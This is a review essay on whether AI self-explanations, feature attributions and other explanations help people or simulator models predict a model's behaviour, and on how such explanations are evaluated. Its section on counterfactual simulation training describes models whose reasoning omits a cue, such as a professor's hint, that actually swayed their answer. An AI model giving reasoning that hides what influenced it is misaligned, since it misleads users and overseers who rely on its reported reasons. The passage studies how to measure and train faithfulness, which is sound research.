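Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth made the missing comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. They paired each of 50 StrategyQA questions with seven follow-up questions. Language models wrote three of these freely. The other four changed the original question in a set way, such as by swapping a word, adding background facts or altering a condition. One original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. A follow-up was whether they could if modified to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

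The 28 participants were student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. They saw GPT-4's answer to an original question, predicted its answer to the follow-up, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they did this again but also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Accuracy went from .614 to .634, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

The number of predictions behind these averages is unclear. A caption gives 100 questions for each type of follow-up, which would make 700 predictions per phase. But 50 questions with seven follow-ups each make 350, and nearly all the published accuracies are multiples of .02, as they would be with 50 questions per type. If there were 350 predictions, .614 is 215 correct answers and .634 is 222, so explanations added seven correct answers.

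A gain of seven correct predictions is well within sampling error. If the two phases are treated as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 9. Even with 700 predictions, it would run from a loss of 3 to a gain of 7. Participants answered the same questions twice, so a test that compared each prediction with its earlier version would be more sensitive. But with 350 predictions, that test would find the gain significant only if at most nine predictions had changed, with eight becoming right and one becoming wrong.

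The human results don't support the claim in Hong and Roth's abstract that self-explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for people as well as models. Hong and Roth stay closer to the evidence in their discussion, where they call the human gains modest and uneven and admit that the study was too small to detect small effects. The type of follow-up question affected accuracy far more than the explanation did. Without explanations, accuracy ranged from .36 when the follow-up altered a condition to .82 when it replaced a word like "all" with "some". Explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +6 points, depending on the type of follow-up.

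Confidence rose much more, by over a point on a five-point scale. Seeing the questions a second time may have contributed. If explanations caused most of the rise, they made people much more confident that they could predict GPT-4 without clearly improving their predictions. Users with such unwarranted confidence might check fewer of the model's answers.

The reasons participants wrote down suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that the follow-up question also involved. One participant read about a programme that provides free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, and used this to predict GPT-4's answer about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. Explanations were less useful when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned. Sometimes a plausible detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. One participant read an explanation that compared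 mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

### Why the simulators gained more

Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two simulators, language models that took the place of the participants. Explanations raised the score of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, by about .30 and that of GPT-4.1 by about .15. These gains are not comparable to the .02 gain for people, because the simulators could decline to answer, which counted as a mistake, whereas people always had to guess.

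Much of the simulators' gain came from answering more questions. In one typical condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 54% of the questions without explanations and 88% with them, while its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at about 86%. It would be fairer to score each refusal as a coin toss. On GPT-4's explanations, that would reduce the average gains from about .30 to .15 for the weaker simulator and from .17 to .09 for the stronger one. These are rough estimates, partly because a few of the published rates can't be right. In one row, a simulator answers 33% of the questions but gets 36% of all questions right.

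Explanations also affected how often the simulators predicted that GPT-4 would repeat its original answer. When that answer was wrong and a language model had written the follow-up question, explanations made this prediction less frequent by 20 to 30 points. The effect was less consistent for other models' explanations. For example, with post-hoc explanations from Llama 3.3, the stronger simulator predicted that the model would repeat a wrong answer slightly more often on five of the seven types of question.

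The weaker simulator made the same prediction as the human participant about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. The stronger simulator did so about 57% of the time. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement on these yes-or-no questions. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily a better substitute for a person, although with so few questions the difference between the two simulators could easily be chance.

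### Explanations from 18 models

A much larger test gave more favourable results. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, evaluated explanations from 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Five language models acted as predictors, and four of them were also among the 18. No people made predictions, so the results show only what language models can extract from an explanation.

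Each model read short descriptions of real or hypothetical cases and made a yes-or-no judgement about each, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. It then explained its judgement. The predictors had to say how the model would judge a second case that differed in at most two features, for example a patient of a different age. For most tasks, the second case came from the same dataset as the first, which kept the changes realistic. There were seven tasks, with 1,000 pairs of cases each.

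This design also reduces the need to guess at a model's other knowledge. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from Chen's work, a model's explanation for why a hummingbird outweighs a pea is that the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A predictor can understand the explanation and still get the model's answer wrong, because the explanation doesn't include the weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

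A predictor that is already right about most cases has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from .70 to .78, the normalised gain is .08/.30, or .27, meaning the explanations corrected about a quarter of the predictor's mistakes. A negative value means that explanations made predictions worse.

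All 18 models had positive gains, from 11% to 37%. The table shows some of them, averaged over the five predictors.

| Model giving the explanations | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain in points | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 69.3% | 76.7% | 7.4 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 35% |
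| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28% |

Very small models gave the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not reliably better. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, gave the most useful explanations.

Explanations from Qwen 3 4B and Claude Opus 4.5 added the same number of points, and Claude's normalised score is higher only because the predictors already knew more about Claude. A perfect score may be impossible, because some models answer the same question differently on different occasions and no explanation can let a predictor know which answer will come up. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even someone who knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would have a normalised gain of 78%, compared with the model's actual gain of 36%.

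The results also varied widely between tasks. Explanations corrected 43% of mistakes about diabetes but only 6% of those about moral dilemmas. Explanations from Gemma 3 12B made predictions about moral dilemmas clearly worse, with a normalised gain of −30%.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors get the second case wrong after reading it. This happened in about 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model. Some of those cases may have been hard. If the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation too, it failed to correct them but did not mislead them.

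### How much of the gain depends on the model explaining itself

To test whether self-explanations help because the model reports its own reasons, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Across the five families, the replacements kept roughly 90% of the benefit to predictors. The normalised gain fell from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude models and from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models.

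Mayne and colleagues take the remaining advantage, which was small but appeared in every model family, as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that an outside model lacks. They may be right, but the other 90% matters more to a person choosing between explanations. Most of what helped the predictors seems to be an account of how a language model would sensibly judge such a case, and another model can supply that account. A high simulatability gain therefore doesn't show that a self-explanation is a faithful report.

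Part of the gain also came from correcting a weakness in the predictors. Without explanations, they too often predicted that changing a feature would change the answer. When the model's answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39% of the time, and explanations reduced this to 12 to 20%. The two strongest predictors, which made this mistake least, gained only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. People may not share this weakness, in which case explanations would have less to correct.

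By the same formula, Hong and Roth's participants had a normalised gain of .020/.386, or about 5%. They answered different questions from the simulators and the estimate is very uncertain, so this doesn't prove that people benefit less than simulators do. But no comparable human result supports the assumption that they benefit as much.

### Whether simulators can stand in for people

Simulators make large tests practical. Mayne and colleagues collected about 406,000 pairs of predictions, while Hong and Roth's participants made a few hundred. These larger tests are useful only if simulators respond to explanations as people do.

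Chen and colleagues found some evidence that language models can stand in for people as predictors. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On StrategyQA, GPT-4 agreed with people at .49, and people agreed with each other at .50. On a second task, predicting which of two replies a model would prefer, the figures were .30 and .27. GPT-3 did much worse on both tasks. These results look better than the 60% agreement in Hong and Roth's study, perhaps because Chen's participants and simulators had to follow the same rule about what an explanation implies. Hong and Roth asked for a guess about behaviour, which leaves more room for different intuitions. They also did not report how often two people would have agreed.

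A simulator may agree with the model without learning anything from the explanation, just by copying an answer that the explanation gives away. Hase and colleagues therefore scored leaking explanations separately in 2020. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise accuracy by 20 points, while the other 10 don't raise it. The overall gain is 18 points. Weighting the two groups equally lowers it to 10, and scoring them separately shows that the explanations help only when they leak the answer. Counterfactual tests largely avoid this problem.

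A simulator may also ignore the explanation and solve the task itself. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, by Antonin Poché and colleagues, tests for this by repeating and extending their earlier ConSim experiments. ConSim uses simulators to compare concept-based explanations, which describe a classifier's internal workings with lists of related words. The new study added feature attributions and written rationales. Its classifiers sorted texts such as film reviews, news stories and short biographies.

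Half the test items were ones the classifier got wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score .5. Poché and colleagues also ran a version in which the simulator received only a description of the task and the names of the classes, without explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs. It still scored above .7 on several datasets. To score that high, it must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, even if it matched every correct output.

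Including many of the classifier's errors is no safeguard if the simulator makes the same mistakes. For instance, both might misclassify a sarcastic film review. The simulator would then appear to have predicted the classifier's error when it had only made the same one.

With that head start, explanations made little difference. They slightly raised the scores of three of the four simulators and lowered the score of the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. Explanations of very different quality could score the same. For biographies of dentists, one method's explanations included words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another's included "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty". Both methods averaged .712 on the set of dentists, physicians and surgeons. Explanations helped most when the classes were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier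 generally lowered its score.

Poché and colleagues caution that these results don't prove that simulators ignore explanations. The explanations may have contained little that the simulators didn't already know. Either way, a high score is poor evidence that an explanation is good.

ConSim addressed the problem by hiding the class names. A simulator that must choose between "Class_0" and "Class_1" has to learn from the examples and explanations which class is which, because knowing what a surgeon's biography looks like isn't enough. To test which explanations would score well under this setup, Poché and colleagues invented one that only named the class. For a biography that the classifier had put in Class_0, the explanation might be "surgeon".

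This explanation outscored every real concept method. It told the simulator what the label meant, after which the simulator could classify the biographies itself, but it revealed nothing about how the classifier worked. Replacing the class names inside explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, since a word like "scalpel" could give the same thing away. Poché and colleagues make five recommendations:

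- Include extra cases that the classifier gets wrong, to bring out behaviour specific to it.
- Compare every method with an explanation that only leaks the label.
- Use several simulators, report their results separately, and favour better ones.
- Repeat the test enough times for stable estimates, and report the size of effects as well as their significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't easily solve from prior knowledge.

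Their own simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations. But they may also be better at solving the task without explanations. Comparing results with and without explanations, as Mayne and colleagues did, avoids counting a simulator's prior knowledge as a gain, though it can't show whether a person with different prior knowledge would gain the same amount.

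### Important sentences against written reasoning

Simulators can still be useful for comparing explanations if researchers then check the best ones with people. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth compared feature attributions with self-explanations. Across 1,204 pairs of questions, GPT-5 mini predicted how three small open models would answer follow-up questions about Wikipedia passages.

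The researchers got attributions by altering parts of the passage and observing how the model's answer changed. They put the most influential parts into a fixed sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In another version, a language model rewrote the selected evidence more fluently. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

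| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Post-hoc self-explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Fluent rewriting of the attribution | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential words alone | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The right amount of narrowing seems to depend on whether the explanation shows words or sentences. Isolated words were useless, and adding them to a sentence made it less helpful. But showing three influential sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. Rewriting the evidence as one smooth sentence removed most of the benefit, perhaps because condensing it lost details that the predictor needed.

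Step-by-step reasoning did far better here than post-hoc explanations, although Chen and colleagues and Hong and Roth's earlier study had found no clear difference between the two. Much of its advantage did not depend on which model produced the reasoning. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points to predictions of Llama's own answers and an average of 18.2 points to predictions of the other models' answers. The reasoning may mostly have helped GPT-5 mini understand the passage.

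The reasoning may also have leaked the answers to some follow-up questions. In one published example, the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. According to the reasoning, which was supposed to explain the answer to a different question, the passage doesn't mention that office. The original question may have concerned the same office, but if the reasoning was addressing the follow-up, it revealed the answer. The large gains need checking for such leaks before they count as evidence that reasoning helps a predictor generalise.

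Hong and Roth also trained a small model to imitate each of the larger ones, with or without their explanations. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently improved the imitation. Attributions that had helped GPT-5 mini make immediate predictions did not reliably help the small model learn. This resembles the difference between an explanation that a person can use while it is on the screen and one that improves their mental model.

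### Training models to be easier to predict

If a simulator can score explanations, developers can train a model to write ones that score well. Hase and colleagues tried this in 2020, and Chen and colleagues later recommended it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied the idea to the step-by-step reasoning of models with up to 235 billion parameters. One version of their method works like this:

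1. The researchers add a cue to a question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.
2. The model reasons and answers with the cue, then answers the same question without it.
3. A simulator reads the question with the cue, the model's reasoning and its answer, and predicts the answer without the cue.
4. If the simulator is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state how the cue influenced it. It can try up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
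5. Training makes successful reasoning more likely and failed reasoning less likely. The researchers then repeat the process from the second step.

Suppose the model answers B with the cue and A without it. If the model never mentions the professor in its reasoning, the simulator will probably expect B both times. The simulator has reason to expect a change if the model says the professor influenced its answer. Training also discourages the model from citing a cue that didn't affect its answer.

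Hase and Potts scored the simulator on both kinds of case by taking the square root of the product of its two success rates. A simulator that detected half of the influential cues and correctly identified 98% of the others as not influential would score √(0.50 × 0.98), or 70%. An ordinary average would be 74%, so the measure penalises a simulator that does well on only one kind of case. Training improved this score by about 35 points and did better than instructing the model to write faithful reasoning or having it reason for longer.

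The second version of the method used related questions written by a language model, much like those in Chen's test. Training improved the simulator's accuracy on these questions by only about 2 points. The researchers had made the questions difficult by keeping only those on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer. Still, this version is closer to the situation of a user who wants a general mental model. The larger improvement concerned only whether a single known cue had changed one answer.

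The improvement also did not carry over from cues that recommend an answer to cues that argue against one. For example, a model that had learned to mention a professor's support for B did not become more open about a professor's doubts. Nor does the training remove the cue's influence. The model may still defer to the professor, as long as it discloses this in its reasoning.

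## Interviews, co-design and questionnaires

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the task. These experiments measured how well people did the task, but not whether they would want an explanation for it in their own work. Researchers can find out what people want through interviews or co-design sessions, in which users try a prototype and help improve it. Questionnaires record what people think they have understood. All three methods rely largely on people's own reports, which may be wrong.

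### Doctors with a diagnostic aid

Wang and colleagues, who wrote that explanations help users narrow down causes and build mental models, tried out their diagnostic aid with 14 hospital doctors. The doctors were 24 to 29 years old and had worked in intensive care for about two months on average. The aid estimated a patient's risk of various conditions from vital signs recorded in the first 24 hours of intensive care. In sessions of about half an hour, each doctor thought aloud while diagnosing one or two patients from real records, and could use as many of the explanations as they liked.

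The doctors mostly narrowed down diagnoses rather than causes of the aid's output. Most of them avoided its predictions and explanations at first because they didn't want to be influenced. They read the vital signs, settled on a diagnosis, and only then looked at the aid's predictions for alternatives. One doctor started from the aid's predictions with his second patient, because it had been accurate about the first, and he reached a wrong diagnosis. He seems to have formed a general picture of the aid from a single success.

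Some of the ways the doctors used the explanations come close to one of the two functions, although Wang and colleagues do not sort the explanations by function. When a predicted risk was higher than the doctors expected, they looked for vital signs that might be responsible. This was the nearest they came to narrowing the causes of an output, and they often preferred to check the readings directly instead of using the chart of feature attributions. Large attributions also drew their attention to particular readings, which suggested further diagnoses.

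Doctors judged whether the aid was sensible by comparing its attributions with their own idea of which vital signs should matter. They skimmed its counterfactual rules for surprises, although some found the long rules tedious. They also wanted to change a reading to see whether a prediction would hold. Each check concerned one patient, so doctors could spot a strange prediction more easily than a general weakness in the aid.

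An experiment that compared explanations chosen beforehand could easily miss some of the doctors' requests. The doctors wanted to see heart traces and notes from physical examinations, even though the aid did not use them. They also wanted to know how common a diagnosis was among similar patients. One doctor found it contradictory that systolic and diastolic blood pressure had opposite effects on the predicted risk of a heart attack. The chart may have described the model correctly, but doctors think of these readings together and wanted to see how they interacted.

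Wang and colleagues recommend showing vital signs and attributions before predicted diagnoses, so that doctors form their own opinion first. This fits what most of the doctors said and did, but the researchers didn't measure whether this order improved their diagnoses. They also sometimes prompted doctors to consider a particular explanation, so the sessions don't show how often doctors would use each one unprompted. The records were real, but no patient's treatment depended on the doctors' answers.

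### Users of a bird identification app

Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 people who used Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. All but one used it at least once a week. They ranged from beginning birders to ornithologists, and from people who knew nothing about AI to people who built AI systems.

The interviewers first showed participants a list of questions about the app's AI, such as what data it used and why it gave a certain answer. For every question, most or all participants said they knew the answer or were curious about it. But when the interviewers asked how much effort they would make to find out, half said they wouldn't go far out of their way. One preferred not to know, saying "I don't want to ruin the mystique." Ticking a box takes almost no effort, so the survey alone would have greatly overstated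 how much people wanted explanations.

Everyone did want information that would help them get better results from the app. Eight people asked for a measure of its confidence. Another wanted it to mark where in a recording it detected each species, because several birds often sing at once. Six wanted a general understanding of what it could and couldn't do, and some had already run their own tests. They had played it other animals' sounds, imitated birds, or removed the location from a photo to see whether the answer changed. These users were building a mental model of the app without any explanations, so that they could control its results.

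The interviewers then showed four kinds of explanation for three real identifications, two of them wrong. Participants mentioned several ways they would use such explanations:

- Fourteen wanted to learn to identify birds without the app.
- Seven wanted to decide when to trust its answers.
- Four wanted to give it better photos or recordings.
- Three, all with a strong background in AI, wanted to send useful feedback to the developers.

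These numbers are counts of the people who raised each use in conversation. More people might have agreed with a use if the interviewers had asked everybody about it.

The most popular use, learning about birds, falls outside the two functions. The learner hopes that the features behind the app's answer are also the ones that distinguish the species. They may not be, even if the explanation is faithful, just as the way the pneumonia model handled asthma was a poor guide to the disease. One participant worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong answer would teach people something false.

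Giving the app better photos is a clear way for users to control it. Some people wanted explanations to help them do this, and so rejected ones that others found attractive. One participant asked about heatmaps and similar photos, "Does it make you take a different photo?" An explanation could pass a prediction test without changing the photos people take.

Fourteen of the 20 participants named prototypes among their favourite explanations. These drew boxes around parts of the bird and matched each one with a similar part of a photo the AI had seen. Participants said birders think and teach this way. Opinions of heatmaps were the most divided, and many participants complained that they just highlighted the bird. One said of the highlighted area, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?" Colin and colleagues had suggested the same weakness as a reason heatmaps failed to help people predict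 how a network would classify foxes.

However, Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's models, so they designed the explanations themselves, and participants knew this. Their preferences therefore concern the form of an explanation. A real system might produce something less appealing, such as a box around a twig matched with another bird's leg. A sharper heatmap might also have been more popular. Two participants who knew about explainable AI asked whether such explanations would reflect how the app really worked, which participants' preferences can't show.

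Interviews can also explore what is at stake for users. *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), which uses the same interviews, lists questions about what people gain when Merlin succeeds and lose when it fails. The interviewers also described a vet who needed to know a sick bird's species to choose a treatment, and asked participants whether they would recommend Merlin to the vet. Such a case would be hard to set up as an experiment. But participants were predicting their own behaviour, and they might act differently in a real case.

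### Watching experts use their tools

Professional users can want a tool and still misread it. In *Gamut*, data scientists tried an interactive tool for examining models. They had different reasons for wanting to understand a model and tailored their explanations to particular audiences, often trading completeness for simplicity or the reverse. They also asked to use the tool in their own work, which is good evidence of demand but doesn't show that they would draw the right conclusions from the tool.

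*Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, examined how well data scientists use two such tools. One was SHAP, and the other builds generalised additive models, which add up a separate effect for each feature that a user can view as a curve. The researchers interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then watched 11 others use the tools to look for such problems. They also surveyed 197 people to measure the results on a larger scale.

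In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) summarise the finding that even data scientists and machine learning engineers took the tools' charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to uncover faults in the data or the model. Technical training doesn't guarantee that people will read an explanation critically. Interviews alone could easily have missed this, because someone who takes a chart at face value is unlikely to report doing so.

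### Claimed understanding before and after a test

Chromik and colleagues also tested whether feature attributions produce the illusion of explanatory depth, which Rozenblit and Keil had found with zips and other everyday devices. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with an AI system's estimate of the borrower's default risk. Based on SHAP scores, red shading marked facts that raised the estimate and blue marked those that lowered it. Participants could view more requests, or invent one and see the system's prediction for it.

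Forty people took part on a video call with a researcher, and another 107 did so online by themselves. Most had no practical knowledge of AI. The study had five steps:

1. The online group spent about five minutes studying the predictions without explanations. The other group skipped this step.
2. Participants explored the predictions with explanations for up to ten minutes.
3. They wrote 50 to 100 words on how the AI made its predictions.
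4. They answered eight questions about what it would predict.
5. They saw their score, along with the AI's predictions and the explanations for them.

After each step, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 1 meant that they could name the features the AI used, a 4 that they knew the features' relative importance, and a 7 that they also knew the effects of particular values and how features interacted.

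| Average rating after | Video call | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the score | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On the test, the video group averaged 2.85 correct answers out of 8 and the online group 2.66. Guessing would have given about 1.9, so people had learned only a little.

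The best evidence of an illusion comes from the video group, whose ratings fell when they tried to write down what they knew, before they had any feedback. The online group, whose ratings hardly changed at that point, had spent less time exploring the explanations (3.8 minutes versus 9.8) and writing (6.7 versus 10.9). Asking users to explain a system may therefore expose gaps in their understanding only if they make an effort. A researcher who stopped after the third step would have concluded that the online group's confidence was justified.

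The later fall in ratings, when people saw their scores, is harder to interpret. Someone who gave a 4 claimed only to know which features mattered more than others. Six of the eight questions required them to place a borrower's risk in the correct one of five ranges, which is more demanding. A person could know that credit history mattered most and still choose the wrong range. Some participants may have been right about what they knew and lowered their rating because the test was harder than they expected.

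The study also can't show whether the explanations improved predictions, since everyone had seen them before the test. The online group's ratings rose from 4.33 to 4.75 after they read the explanations, but by then they had also spent more time with the system. Hong and Roth's participants likewise became more confident after reading explanations.

Six people in the video group thought aloud, and their comments suggest how users turn explanations of single predictions into a mental model. They looked for patterns in the colours, then studied cases that broke them. They all realised that features interacted, but often misjudged how much. Some remembered fragments, such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk", and missed that another feature, such as gender, had also contributed. Some assumed that if having two dependants raised the risk, having one must raise it by less, and called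 the AI illogical when this didn't hold. Their comments showed how they reached these mistakes, which a test score would not.

### Questionnaires about explanations and predictability

Researchers often want a measure that is quicker than an interview or a test. In 2018, Robert Hoffman and colleagues proposed an explanation satisfaction scale, on which users rate, for example, whether an explanation has enough detail and tells them how to use the system. Researchers could use these ratings to learn that users find an explanation too long or irrelevant to their goals, but not to learn that it is false, and a user who has the illusion of understanding will probably give a false explanation a high score.

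Ratings were mostly a poor guide to accuracy in the experiments by Hase and Bansal and by Baer and colleagues, but a more specific question might do better. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a questionnaire about how well users feel they can predict a system. They cut 60 statements to six using expert ratings, interviews with online workers and a trial with 200 people. Users rate their agreement with each statement, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give," from 1 to 7, and the score is the average.

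In the trial, people saw examples of how an invented system sorted coloured shapes into two classes. The trial had five versions, which differed in how many examples people saw and how consistent the system was. People felt less able to predict the system when they had less basis for predicting it, and the version they saw accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. Scores differed clearly between versions in 6 of the 10 possible pairs. People's answers to the six statements agreed closely, which suggests that the statements measure a single feeling but doesn't show that the feeling is accurate.

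A second study checked the scale against people's actual predictions. Another 200 people saw how a simple program had classified 20 restaurant reviews, half of them wrongly. The program added up a positive or negative score for each word and made mistakes such as misreading negations. Some people saw heatmaps or bar charts of how much each word counted, and others saw no explanation. Two groups without explanations saw versions of the program with random noise added to the word scores. Everyone then predicted the program's output for new reviews and filled in the questionnaire.

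People's scores had almost no correlation with their accuracy (.05). Schuff and colleagues nevertheless report that feeling able to predict the program does predict accuracy, based on a statistical model that allows for curved relationships and adjusts for trust, time taken and other variables. In that model, people who trusted the program more predicted it less accurately. People who felt able to predict it also tended to trust it, so the two tendencies may have cancelled out in the simple correlation.

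This result may be useful for theories of trust, but the questionnaire can't replace a prediction test. A designer who knew only that one user had scored 6 and another 4 could hardly tell which would predict the program better. Schuff and colleagues also report that accuracy did not predict people's scores when they reversed the statistical model. In an ordinary linear regression with the same other variables, tests in the two directions would give the same result, so the difference probably comes from the method, not the users.

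Comparing the groups shows more directly that how well people feel they can predict the program can differ from how well they actually can. Random noise made people's predictions worse, but they didn't feel significantly less able to predict the program. People who saw heatmaps felt more able to predict it than people who saw the same information in bar charts, but the two groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly. The heatmap group also trusted the program less, so a trust questionnaire would have ranked the two formats in the opposite order from the new questionnaire.

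Schuff and colleagues suggest that people may have formed their own judgments of the reviews and mistaken these for knowledge of the program. The coloured shapes in the first study gave them nothing similar to rely on, which could be why their feelings were more sensitive to the program's behaviour there. This is plausible but untested, since the two studies differed in other ways. Researchers could test it by replacing the words in the reviews with invented ones, so that people could rely only on the program's past outputs.
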